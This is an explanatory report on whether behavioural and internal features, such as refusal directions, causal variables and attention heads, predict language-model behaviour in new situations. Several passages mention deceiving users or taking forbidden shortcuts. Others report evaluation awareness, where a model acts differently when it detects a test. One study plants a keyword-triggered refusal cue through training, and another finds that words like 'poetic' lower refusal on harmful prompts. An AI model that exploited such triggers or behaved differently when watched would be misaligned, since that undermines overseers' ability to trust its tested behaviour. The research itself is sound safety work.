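# Which features of an AI system's decision process reliably predict its behaviour across situations

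## What it means for a feature to predict behaviour across situations

Developers test an AI system on a finite set of inputs before releasing it, and users then give it inputs that nobody tested. Predicting behaviour across situations means using the test results to say in advance what the system will do with those untested inputs. When new inputs resemble the tested ones, counting past results can be enough. For example, a model that refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests in testing will probably refuse about as many of the next 100 if they are similar. When the new requests differ in wording, topic or setting, the prediction needs more evidence, which people usually look for in how the system gets from input to output.

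In this report, a feature is any measurable property of how a system turns input into output that might predict its behaviour. This includes behavioural properties, such as a trait that appears across many conversations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, often use the word more narrowly to mean a unit of internal representation.

"Decision process" means the computation between input and output, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) similarly treats a system as if it chose its actions using a world model, a set of equations for what causes what, without making claims about its actual cognitive architecture. A motive is then a candidate feature like any other, worth attributing to a system if doing so improves forecasts.

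Most of the systems discussed here are language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and pass each token through a stack of layers. Some candidate features lie inside the network, such as an attention pattern, which is how heavily the network draws on each earlier token while it processes the current one. Others describe behaviour. A persona is a pattern of behaviour that fits one short character description across tasks, and traits, values and motives are similar attributions. Sensitivity to a cue in the prompt, even a single word, is also a candidate. Researchers mostly want to use these features to predict propensity, which is how often a system does something it is able to do.

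Researchers disagree about whether to look for such features in a system's behaviour or in its internals. *Position* (2026), which favours behavioural tests, accepts that analysing a network's internals can support strong claims about causes within the system, but argues that such findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that generalise across environments and tasks. On the other side, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, argue that two models with identical outputs may run on very different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that breaks when the inputs change.

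### Why behaviour leaves its cause open

Bellot and colleagues formalise the problem with a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, and the system has learned exactly what each treatment does in the population it serves. The researchers describe two world models the system might have. Both models divide patients into five equally common types. The models differ in how the types respond, but they give the same frequency for every combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome that an observer could record. In both, treatment 1 succeeds for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the system prescribes treatment 1 whichever model it has.

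If a hospital extended the system to patients who also take a drug that holds blood pressure at one fixed level, the two models would predict different success rates. Under one model, treatment 1 succeeds for 80 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. The system's choice therefore depends on which model it uses, and no number of records from the original patients can show which one that is.

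Past behaviour can still help an observer rule out decisions in a new setting. Bellot and colleagues prove a condition, computable from the behavioural record, for when at least one decision can be ruled out. They call such a system weakly predictable, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Roughly, ruling decisions out is easier when the circumstances of the new setting were already common in the old data. The medical AI does not meet the condition for either treatment, so neither can be ruled out. The theorem also assumes that the system correctly predicts the effects of its own decisions in the original setting and always takes the decision that is best according to its world model. A real language model may do neither, in which case an observer can presumably rule out less.

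*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two hypotheses about a system as behaviourally equivalent under a test regime if they assign the same probabilities to everything the regime can record. Equivalent hypotheses may still predict different behaviour outside the regime.

Looking inside the system does not by itself remove the ambiguity. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy model that translates English into Spanish and has learned from text in which every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. One neuron, a single unit of the network, causes the model to use the masculine article *el*. The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias. Or it may respond to men, in which case the model may only be expressing what the sentence states.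 The two readings agree perfectly on text like the training text. Inputs like the ones on which researchers found or fitted a feature are called in distribution, and inputs that differ from them in a known way are called out of distribution. Only out-of-distribution inputs can separate the two readings.

### A refusal example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants to know what makes a language model refuse some requests. In this invented example, the test set holds 100 harmful requests, all containing the word "poison", and 100 harmless requests, none containing it. The model refuses 96 of the harmful requests and 2 of the harmless ones. It might refuse because a request is harmful or because the prompt contains "poison". Both hypotheses correctly predict the same 194 of the 200 outcomes.

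The developer then writes 50 harmful requests that avoid the word and 50 harmless ones that include it, such as a question about which houseplants poison cats.

| Invented prompts | Number | Refused | Correct if harm decides | Correct if the word decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, with the word | 100 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Harmless, without the word | 100 | 2 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful, without the word | 50 | 8 | 8 | 42 |
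| Harmless, with the word | 50 | 41 | 9 | 41 |

Harmfulness correctly predicts the model's response to 17 of the 100 new prompts, and the word correctly predicts 83. The developer has found a trigger, which is a narrow cue that sets off a behaviour in some contexts but predicts little about the model's behaviour in others. The developer can't use it to predict how the model will treat a harmful request in French, or a harmful step in a long programming task. A stable driver is a feature that keeps predicting the same behaviour when the wording, topic and setting change. If the model had refused 44 of the harmful requests without the word and only 5 of the harmless ones with it, harmfulness would have predicted 89 of the 100 responses correctly. That would have made it a candidate for a stable driver, but only a candidate, because the developer had varied little besides the wording.

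Real models fall somewhere between these two outcomes. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added a single harm-related word, irrelevant to the request, to the end of prompts that eight language models had been answering. Refusal rose in every model, by between 10 and 49 percentage points. Words that belong to the request also affect refusal. In harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse, replacing one well-chosen word with a synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, whereas replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points.

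A word's effect also depends on the prompt around it, as one would expect of a trigger. Zhang and colleagues ranked 71,583 words by how far each pushed one model's internal state towards refusal. They did this once on harmless prompts that the model often refused and once on harmless prompts that it almost never refused. The two rankings correlated at only 0.32. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile in the first ranking and the 70th in the second.

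Training can plant such a cue directly. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used 256 harmful queries to train five model variants, one for each of the keywords *drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*. In each variant's training data, only the 51 or so responses to queries containing its keyword included an explicit statement of refusal; the other responses gave a rationale without one. When tested on 250 harmless queries that look harmful, each variant complied less with those containing its keyword and treated the rest largely as before.

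### The instruments

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. At each layer and each token, they form a long list, or vector. A "direction" is a fixed pattern across the entries of that list, and the pattern can be strongly present, absent or reversed.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. For example, a probe trained on activations from harmful and harmless requests learns a weighted sum that tells them apart. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it.

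AUROC, a common score for probes and other detectors, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it can stay high in a new setting even if all the detector's scores drift upwards and a fixed threshold starts to flag more negative cases as positive.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations as it runs, to test whether its behaviour changes. In one popular method, researchers compute the direction v by averaging the activations over examples of one behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of its opposite. An activation h then becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation tests for the same change by removing or neutralising an internal component, which may be a whole block of the network or only the part of h that lies along one direction.

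A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or other models can then label these features in words. This method can find candidate features that nobody thought to look for. However, Barez and colleagues report that retraining with a different random seed often preserves fewer than half of the features.

In a prompt edit, researchers change only one element of the input, sample the model's answer repeatedly with and without the change, and compare how often the behaviour occurs. This requires no access to the network's internals. Zhang and colleagues made prompt edits that added words or used synonyms, and mostly sampled ten answers per prompt.

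Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect predictor could reach, given the random error in the measured behaviour. In another invented example, the true refusal rates for a set of prompts average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04). Sampling ten answers per prompt adds error with a variance of about 0.021, so even someone who knew every true rate could expect a correlation of only √(0.04/0.061), or about 0.81, with the measured rates. With 100 answers per prompt, the ceiling rises to about 0.97. A feature that correlates at 0.75 is therefore close to the ceiling with ten answers per prompt but well below it with 100.

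### Four tests of a candidate feature

Lee and colleagues say that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They grade four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, and find that none yet meets all three standards. The four tests below apply much the same standards in a form that also fits behavioural features.

One test of a feature is whether it predicts behaviour in new situations. Zhang and colleagues built their refusal direction from 96 prompts. To each prompt they appended 24 harm words and, separately, 24 neutral words of matched length ("bomb" and "garden", for instance), and they averaged the difference in activations just before the answer begins. They then used the direction to rank the vocabulary, drew 40 words from across the ranking, and appended them to prompts they had held back. In the model used to develop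 the method, words from the top of the ranking raised the refusal rate by 0.367, words from the bottom lowered it by 0.165, and the ranking correlated with the measured changes at 0.92. In the other seven models, each with its own direction and ranking, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

A result like that shows only that a feature predicts behaviour across the particular change the researchers made, and it does not explain why the feature works. The size of the change matters a great deal, because new prompts from the same collection are still more or less in distribution. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that other researchers found with a sparse autoencoder on chat-formatted text. It failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

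Steering, ablation and prompt edits test whether changing a feature changes the behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues added their direction, at one and a half times its natural size, to the activations on unaltered prompts, refusal rose by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. Subtracting it from prompts with an added harm word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points. Random directions of equal size changed refusal by at most 2 points.

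Such a result establishes causal influence in the setting where the researchers intervened, but they may not have found the mechanism, because one intervention can disturb several features at once or open a route that the network does not normally take. For a stronger claim, Barez and colleagues want evidence that the behaviour disappears without the feature (necessity), that the feature alone can produce it (sufficiency), and that other behaviours do not change (specificity). A null result is also weak evidence, because networks often hold the same information in several places and ablating one copy may change nothing. A feature can still predict behaviour without passing these tests. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that internal structures predict which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar inputs even when the model's use of the rule does not rely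 on them.

One test of a feature is whether it predicts behaviour better than a simple baseline. In the poison example, a probe that predicts refusal with an AUROC of 0.95 is not a discovery if a text search for the word "poison" does as well. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines as one of the field's persistent problems. For probes, they recommend a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's accuracy.

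Zhang and colleagues compared their direction with 1,000 random ones, and in every model it predicted the effect of added words better than at least 997 of them. Random directions are a weak baseline, and the comparison with human guesses is more informative. The researchers had hand-picked 24 words that they thought might lower refusal, in classes such as authorisation, education and fiction, but no class did. The ten words at the far end of the direction's scale named literary styles and tones, similar to "poetic" and "whimsical", and they lowered refusal by about 19 points on harmful prompts and 30 on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse. Beating a baseline shows that a feature carries information the baseline lacks, and the claim is only as strong as the baseline. If the feature only matches the baseline, the result is harder to interpret, because a probe and a word search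 may agree in distribution and disagree outside it, so the comparison has to be repeated on the new inputs.

A low correlation between a feature and a behaviour could mean that the feature is a poor predictor or that the measurement of the behaviour is noisy, so it helps to know how well the measurement repeats. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response was a refusal. Its labels agreed with its own labels from a second pass, and with those of another judge, at a kappa of at least 0.96 (kappa is agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). They also checked whether the feature's measurement repeated, and found that rankings from two separate halves of the prompts correlated at 0.95.

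A repeatable measurement can still fail to capture the behaviour of interest. The judge looked for a sentence in which the assistant declines, so a response that declines and then helps anyway would count as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored, in one model, whether the response delivered what the user wanted, and steering moved that score by 7 to 8 points in the opposite direction to refusal. More sampling cannot correct for evaluation awareness, a model's internal or stated recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, extra samples from the same test give a more precise estimate of how often it shows the behaviour when tested, not of how often it does so in other situations.

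## Internal variables that predict when a language model will be right

Correctness is a convenient behaviour for testing whether internal features predict anything out of distribution, because many questions have one known correct answer, while deciding whether a response counts as a refusal is partly a matter of judgement. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mostly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They located internal variables that cause the model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then altered the inputs and checked whether the same variables could separate right answers from wrong ones. A method built on those variables was the best predictor for eight of the ten alterations. A later study of computer code found a smaller and less consistent benefit.

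### The price task as a causal model

In one of the tasks, the model must say whether an item's price falls between a lower and an upper bound, with all three amounts drawn from 0 to 20 dollars. The correct answer depends on two comparisons, and it is yes when the price is both above the lower bound and below the upper one.

Written this way, the task is a small causal model, meaning a set of variables with rules for how each one determines the next. It also predicts what would happen if somebody changed a variable by hand. If the bounds are $5 and $10 and the item costs $12, the lower-bound check is true, the upper-bound check is false, and the answer is no. Setting the upper-bound check to true would change the answer to yes, while setting the lower-bound check to false would leave it at no.

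A neural network is also a causal model, with very many variables. Causal abstraction is the study of when a small causal model correctly describes a large one. The price model describes the network if one part of the activations plays the role of the lower-bound check, another part plays the role of the upper-bound check, and changing those parts changes the network's answer as the price model predicts. Correct answers alone can't establish this, because the network might reach them by another procedure. Huang and colleagues took the price model (or "high-level model", in their terms) from earlier researchers, who had proposed it and tested it in a language model called Alpaca.

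### Locating a variable by swapping it

Huang and colleagues use distributed alignment search to find where the network holds a variable. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. They copy part of the source's activations into the base run at a chosen layer and token, and the base run continues through the remaining layers. Campos, Klassert and Ulges compare this to debugging in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026). A programmer pauses two runs of a program, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first run now produces the output expected for that value.

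In a network the variable usually spreads across many entries of the activations, so the search has to learn which directions to copy. If r_base and r_source are the two sets of activations, the swap produces

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of the matrix Q are directions of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. QᵀQ r is the part of r that lies along those directions, and (I − QᵀQ) r is the rest. For example, suppose the base is (3, 5, 1), the source is (−2, 7, 4), and the only direction is the first entry. The swap replaces the base's first entry with the source's, giving (−2, 5, 1).

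Huang and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 pairs of inputs that the language model had answered correctly. For each pair, the price model predicts the answer after the swap. If the base is the $12 item above and the source is a $7 item with the same bounds, copying the upper-bound check should change the base's answer from no to yes, and copying the lower-bound check should change nothing. Training adjusts Q to make the predicted answers more probable, without changing the network's weights.

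Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well this has worked. It is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[answer after swap i = answer predicted for swap i]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues found both checks at the token for the whole-dollar part of the item's price, the lower-bound check at layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check at layers 11 and 12. The network's procedure also seemed to depart a little from the tidy version. When the price failed the lower-bound check, the network apparently went straight to "no" without using the upper-bound check.

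### Two ways to turn a variable into a prediction

Counterfactual simulation applies the swap to a single new input. Suppose the model answers yes to a question in a format it was not tested on. If it is still following the price model, both checks must have come out true. The researchers copy its upper-bound check into a familiar question that fails only that check, and see whether the answer changes from no to yes. They repeat this with k familiar questions. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, which is in effect the interchange intervention accuracy of one input. If the score is low, the model's yes probably did not come from the check, and the method treats the answer as likely to be wrong.

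Averaging over many familiar questions cancels out their other details, such as exact prices, so the calculation estimates how reliably the variable alone determines the answer. It needs no examples of wrong answers, but it requires k extra runs of the network for every answer it scores.

Value probing avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier on the located part of the activations to identify the variable's value, such as true or false, again using only correct answers. The score for a new input is the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely value. A low score means that the activations do not clearly encode any of the values.

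Two comparison methods do not use the causal model. The first is output confidence, the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Huang and colleagues tried four versions, using either the first few tokens or only those that state the answer, at two settings of temperature (a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities). The second is a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers. They put it at the last token of the prompt, which is a common choice, and also at tokens that play no part in the solution. They also put the same kind of probe on the causal variable itself, which helps separate the benefit of looking in the right place from the benefit of the new methods.

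### Ten changes to five tasks

Besides the price task, the model had to pick out the name that appears only once in a short sentence with two characters, name the country a city is in, and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. In the remaining task, a system prompt told the model to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, and a user then asked which book a passage came from. A response was correct if it withheld the information.

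For each task, Huang and colleagues chose two changes that made the model less accurate but left the correct procedure the same. The drop in accuracy ranged from 1 percentage point (longer Harry Potter passages) to 27 (a rewording of the name task). They fitted every method on the original format only. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the figures below are AUROCs averaged over three random splits. The confidence column shows the score of whichever of the four versions did best on that row.

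| Task | Change | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price range | Lira sign replaces dollar sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Price range | Typing errors | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| Unrepeated name | Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Unrepeated name | Reworded question | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.815 |
| Country of a city | Template in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
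| Country of a city | Worked examples all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| Multiple choice | Extra option asserting that A is correct | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The price task shows why in-distribution scores are a poor guide to choosing a method. On the original dollar questions, the last-token probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907, so a developer with only those results would choose the probe. Changing the currency sign reduced the model's accuracy only from 96 to 91 per cent, but the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.856.

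The probe trained on right and wrong answers also scored 0.955 in distribution when it read the causal variable, but it fell to 0.693 out of distribution. Value probing, which learns the values of that same variable, fell from 0.888 to 0.777. A probe trained on right and wrong answers may pick up whatever accompanies errors in dollar questions, even when it reads from a causal location.

Across all ten changes, counterfactual simulation averages 0.862, compared with 0.745 for value probing, 0.723 for the best single version of confidence, and 0.714 for the last-token probe. The same kind of probe averages 0.684 on irrelevant tokens and 0.781 on causal variables, so the probe's location seems to matter, and counterfactual simulation seems to add something beyond location.

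The results behind these averages vary widely. Counterfactual simulation leads the best non-causal method on each row by 0.064 on average, but about 70 per cent of that lead comes from two rows, the lira sign and the Chinese names. Some of its eight wins are small enough to be noise. With typing errors, for instance, it leads the last-token probe by 0.035, and the standard deviation across splits is 0.05. However, this comparison is harsher than the one a developer would face in practice, because a developer could not know beforehand which non-causal method would do best on a given change.

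In the country task, Huang and colleagues varied the country used in the worked examples. Here, at least, counterfactual simulation had little advantage over confidence when the change was mild and a large advantage when it was severe. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89 per cent accurate, and confidence at its better setting scored 0.933, against 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. With examples from Suriname, the model was 72 per cent accurate, and confidence at the same setting scored 0.739, against 0.931. Counterfactual simulation scored between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries tested.

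Two details of the method make the results less general than they look. The figures in the table come from a version that extracts the answer from the model's text and compares it with the predicted one, which requires knowing in advance what answers look like. A version that avoids this requirement by using only the probabilities of the first tokens scored 0.624 on the lira questions, about the same as the last-token probe. In the name task, the value that the variable ought to have can come from either the model's answer or the input. Taking it from the input amounts to already knowing the correct answer, so only taking it from the model's answer would help someone who doesn't.

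Huang and colleagues also did not compare their methods with predictions from any simple property of the input, such as how close the price is to a bound in the price task. If most errors occur when the price is close to a bound, that distance might predict them under any currency sign without access to activations.

### Why a causal variable should survive a change of format

Huang and colleagues argue on a conference poster that if a model solves a task reliably, it probably has a systematic procedure for it. If it then runs the same procedure on an unfamiliar input, they argue, its answer is probably right as well.

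A feature that merely accompanies correct answers can stop predicting them when the situation changes. Suppose that in dollar questions the model errs mostly on prices with two decimal places. A probe could then score well by detecting decimals, but it would fail once the errors had another source. A causal variable remains predictive for as long as the model uses the same procedure, because the answer depends on it. In the name task, Huang and colleagues mapped which combinations of token and layer predicted correctness. Many did so on English names, but very few still did on Chinese names, and those few coincided with the places where swaps changed the answer.

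Networks hold some information that has little effect on what they do. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct contain a readable estimate of the model's output entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens). Steering this estimate across its full range of 0.93 nats, a unit of entropy, moved the actual entropy by 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. If the estimate controlled the output, the entropy should have moved by nearly the full range. The test used only eight passages of each kind, but steering a related direction in the activations, one that represents surprise, did move the entropy by roughly the intended amount.

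The second step of the argument is the weaker one. When the expected value comes from the model's own answer, counterfactual simulation checks whether the answer follows from the variable, but not whether the variable has the right value. If the lira sign led the network to compute a clear but false value for the upper-bound check, the wrong answer would still follow from that value and the score would be high. The method works to the extent that errors on unfamiliar inputs occur because the procedure breaks down, rather than because it runs normally and produces a wrong result.

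A strong causal effect also doesn't guarantee that a variable predicts correctness well. Interchange intervention accuracy and AUROC generally rose together, but the relationship disappeared as interchange intervention accuracy approached 1, and some early-layer variables with strong causal effects predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right, in which case the error must arise later. A feature also doesn't have to be causal to be useful. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* that purely observational tools can predict out-of-distribution behaviour in small networks.

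### The same methods applied to code

Campos and colleagues tested whether the advantage extends to newer models and a less artificial task. They had two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge in one word whether each program was correct. The models were mediocre judges, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of working programs they accepted and the share of faulty ones they rejected) between 57 and 74 per cent. The researchers learned a six-dimensional subspace that controls this verdict and used it to predict when the verdict was right.

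In one test, they fitted the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and applied them to programs for new problems in another of the three. The AUROCs for verdict correctness, averaged over the languages, were as follows.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
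| Probe on full activations | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the pattern resembles the one Huang and colleagues found, though on a smaller scale. The probe and the two causal methods perform about equally well in the familiar language, but the causal methods' performance drops less in a new one. Value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average (95 per cent interval ±0.021). For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. The experiment made gpt-oss answer at once, which may have put it at a disadvantage because it normally reasons at length first.

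The advantage did not reliably carry over to a different kind of programming problem. Campos and colleagues fitted the predictors for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and applied them to BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. All the trained methods scored slightly worse than chance, between 0.453 and 0.485, while plain confidence scored 0.552. In the other direction, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, close to confidence at 0.669.

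Some of the code results support the causal account. In Qwen3-Coder, at the layer chosen for prediction, the learned subspace scored 0.70 to 0.75 in new languages, while random subspaces of the same size scored 0.48 to 0.61, so the benefit does not come merely from using fewer dimensions. Value probing matched counterfactual simulation there, which would make the simulation's extra runs unnecessary. In the earlier study, however, value probing was clearly weaker.

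Other results count against using interchange intervention accuracy to choose a variable. In gpt-oss, swaps at layers 17 to 21 changed the verdict as intended 91 to 95 per cent of the time, but value probing at those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than with random subspaces. At layers 11 and 13, where only 54 to 64 per cent of swaps succeeded, value probing scored 0.56 to 0.68. In Qwen3-Coder, however, layers with an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.95 predicted well. Campos and colleagues also note, citing earlier work, that more than one subspace may pass the swap test.

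Most of the causal methods' advantage came from recognising problems on which the model judged badly. When ranking verdicts on different programs for the same problem, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62 in a new language. The causal methods were no better than the best non-causal one at predicting whether the program itself worked. In the familiar language, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's activations before the model had written any code scored 0.891 on this task, against 0.886 for a probe with access to the finished program. Much of the signal therefore concerns how hard the problem is for the model. This is useful for deciding what to check, but it is a much simpler feature than a variable in the model's reasoning about a program.

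### How far this goes towards predicting behaviour

Researchers have to know a mechanism before they can look for it. Huang and colleagues took all their causal models from earlier research, and their results were best where that research was most complete, on the price and name tasks. MMLU questions on abstract algebra and international law share little except the multiple-choice format, so the causal variable for MMLU is only the position of the chosen option. It captures how the model reports a choice but almost nothing about how the model reached it. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 on the unaltered questions, below confidence at 0.810, and it was best on only one of the two altered sets. Huang and colleagues hope that automated tools will propose causal models in future. Their search also assumes that a variable lies along straight directions in the activations, which may not hold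 for every concept.

Both methods can make predictions only once the model is processing the new input, because they read the activations it produces, and counterfactual simulation also needs the model's answer. A developer could use them to flag doubtful answers in a new format without knowing the correct ones, but could not use them to predict how well the model will do on Japanese prompts before running any. Because the test sets were built so that half the answers were wrong, the AUROCs also do not show how many false alarms such a flag would raise in ordinary use, where a model might be wrong 4 per cent of the time.

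Correctness also differs from propensity. The correct answer to the price question follows from the prices, so researchers can write down the procedure the model should follow. No comparable procedure exists for deciding whether to deceive a user or take a forbidden shortcut, and a model that does either may be making no computational error. The Harry Potter task comes closest to testing propensity, because it involves predicting whether the model will withhold an answer it can give. The causal variable in that task was refusal, at layer 18, and the results were mixed. Counterfactual simulation did slightly better than output confidence on the reworded question, 0.772 to 0.739, but the best version of output confidence did better on longer passages, 0.931 to 0.860.

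## Attention patterns that reveal a learned rule without carrying it out

Huang and colleagues predicted behaviour best from variables that help produce a model's answer. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (first posted in July 2025 and since revised), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found internal patterns that also predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, although removing the patterns can leave that behaviour unchanged or strengthen it. They trained hundreds of small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) and used each network's attention on familiar inputs to predict which of two rules it would apply to unfamiliar ones.

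### Two rules that fit the same training data

In the main experiment, each model reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and answers true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule adds a condition: reading from left to right, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j of n brackets, the rules are

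counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The string `())(` distinguishes the counting rule from the nesting rule. It has two brackets of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule. Its first three brackets include two closing brackets but only one opening bracket, so it is false under the nesting rule.

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a model can learn either rule and score perfectly on new strings of the same kind. For the out-of-distribution test, Li and colleagues used 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule. A model that follows only the counting rule labels all of them true, and one that follows only the nesting rule labels all of them false, so the share labelled false measures how closely a model follows the nesting rule.

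The 270 models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer (each head computes its own attention pattern), and one of three levels of weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's weights during training. For each of the 18 combinations, the researchers trained 15 models with different random starting weights and data orders. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar ones, 66 models labelled every string true and 28 labelled at least 90 per cent of them false, including three that labelled them all false. Changing only the starting weights or the data order could move a model's score on these strings by more than 90 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that rule-following is categorical because the models form clusters, but many models, especially those with three layers, fell between the two rules.

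### Reading the rule from attention

Each model gives its answer at a marker that ends the string, so the researchers looked at how strongly each head attends from that marker to each bracket. They call a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones in the string up to and including that bracket. In "())(", only the third bracket is a violation.

A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates all the violations from all the other brackets. It counts as a hierarchical head if it does this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both. To make predictions, Li and colleagues applied this definition only to familiar strings. Properly nested strings have no violations, so the researchers were in effect identifying the heads on strings that both rules label false. A model that only counts brackets has no obvious need to mark the places where closing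 brackets get ahead, so a head that marks them suggests that the model has learned the nesting rule.

Nearly all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations than to other brackets. Sign-matching heads do so only when the string's last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other brackets. Among models with any hierarchical head, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent had only the violation-detecting type, and 8 per cent had both.

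No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. The absence of a hierarchical head is weaker evidence, because 32 per cent of the models that rejected more than half of the strings had none. A network can also check nesting while spreading its attention almost evenly.

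The researchers then compared the head test with two other predictors of whether a new model would fall in the nesting cluster. One used general attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position attended to, with no reference to nesting. The other used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). They scored all three predictors by AUROC.

| Predictor | New models, settings mixed | New models, setting held out |
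| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone predict best when the new models share settings with the models used for fitting. They are almost useless when all the models with one combination of depth and weight decay are held out, but attention still helps. The head test's lower score, 0.73, is more informative because it comes from the held-out sets, which compare models with the same depth and weight decay. The mixed sets include one-layer models, which are easy to rank. The test has nothing to fit, so its score differs between the columns only because the sets compare different models.

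The general statistics did as well as the hand-designed head test. Attention on familiar strings therefore contains information about the rule, but this result gives little support to the specific claim that those heads track nesting.

Lee and colleagues judged that attention fails all three of their standards for interpretability, including prediction. Attention did meet the prediction standard in the bracket models, though in a setting built for the purpose.

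### Forming English questions

The second experiment used 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million weights, and they differ essentially only in random seed. A model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or move the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). In training, these auxiliaries are always the same word. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the linear rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

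Li and colleagues searched the first three layers of each model for an attention head that, just before the question begins, puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models. Of those 59, 76 per cent favoured the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar sentences, and these made up 85 per cent of all the models that favoured it.

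Those percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the hierarchical rule, so always guessing that rule would have been right for 67 per cent of models. The share was 76 per cent among models with the head and roughly 40 per cent (about 8 of 20) among those without it. The AUROC was 0.76.

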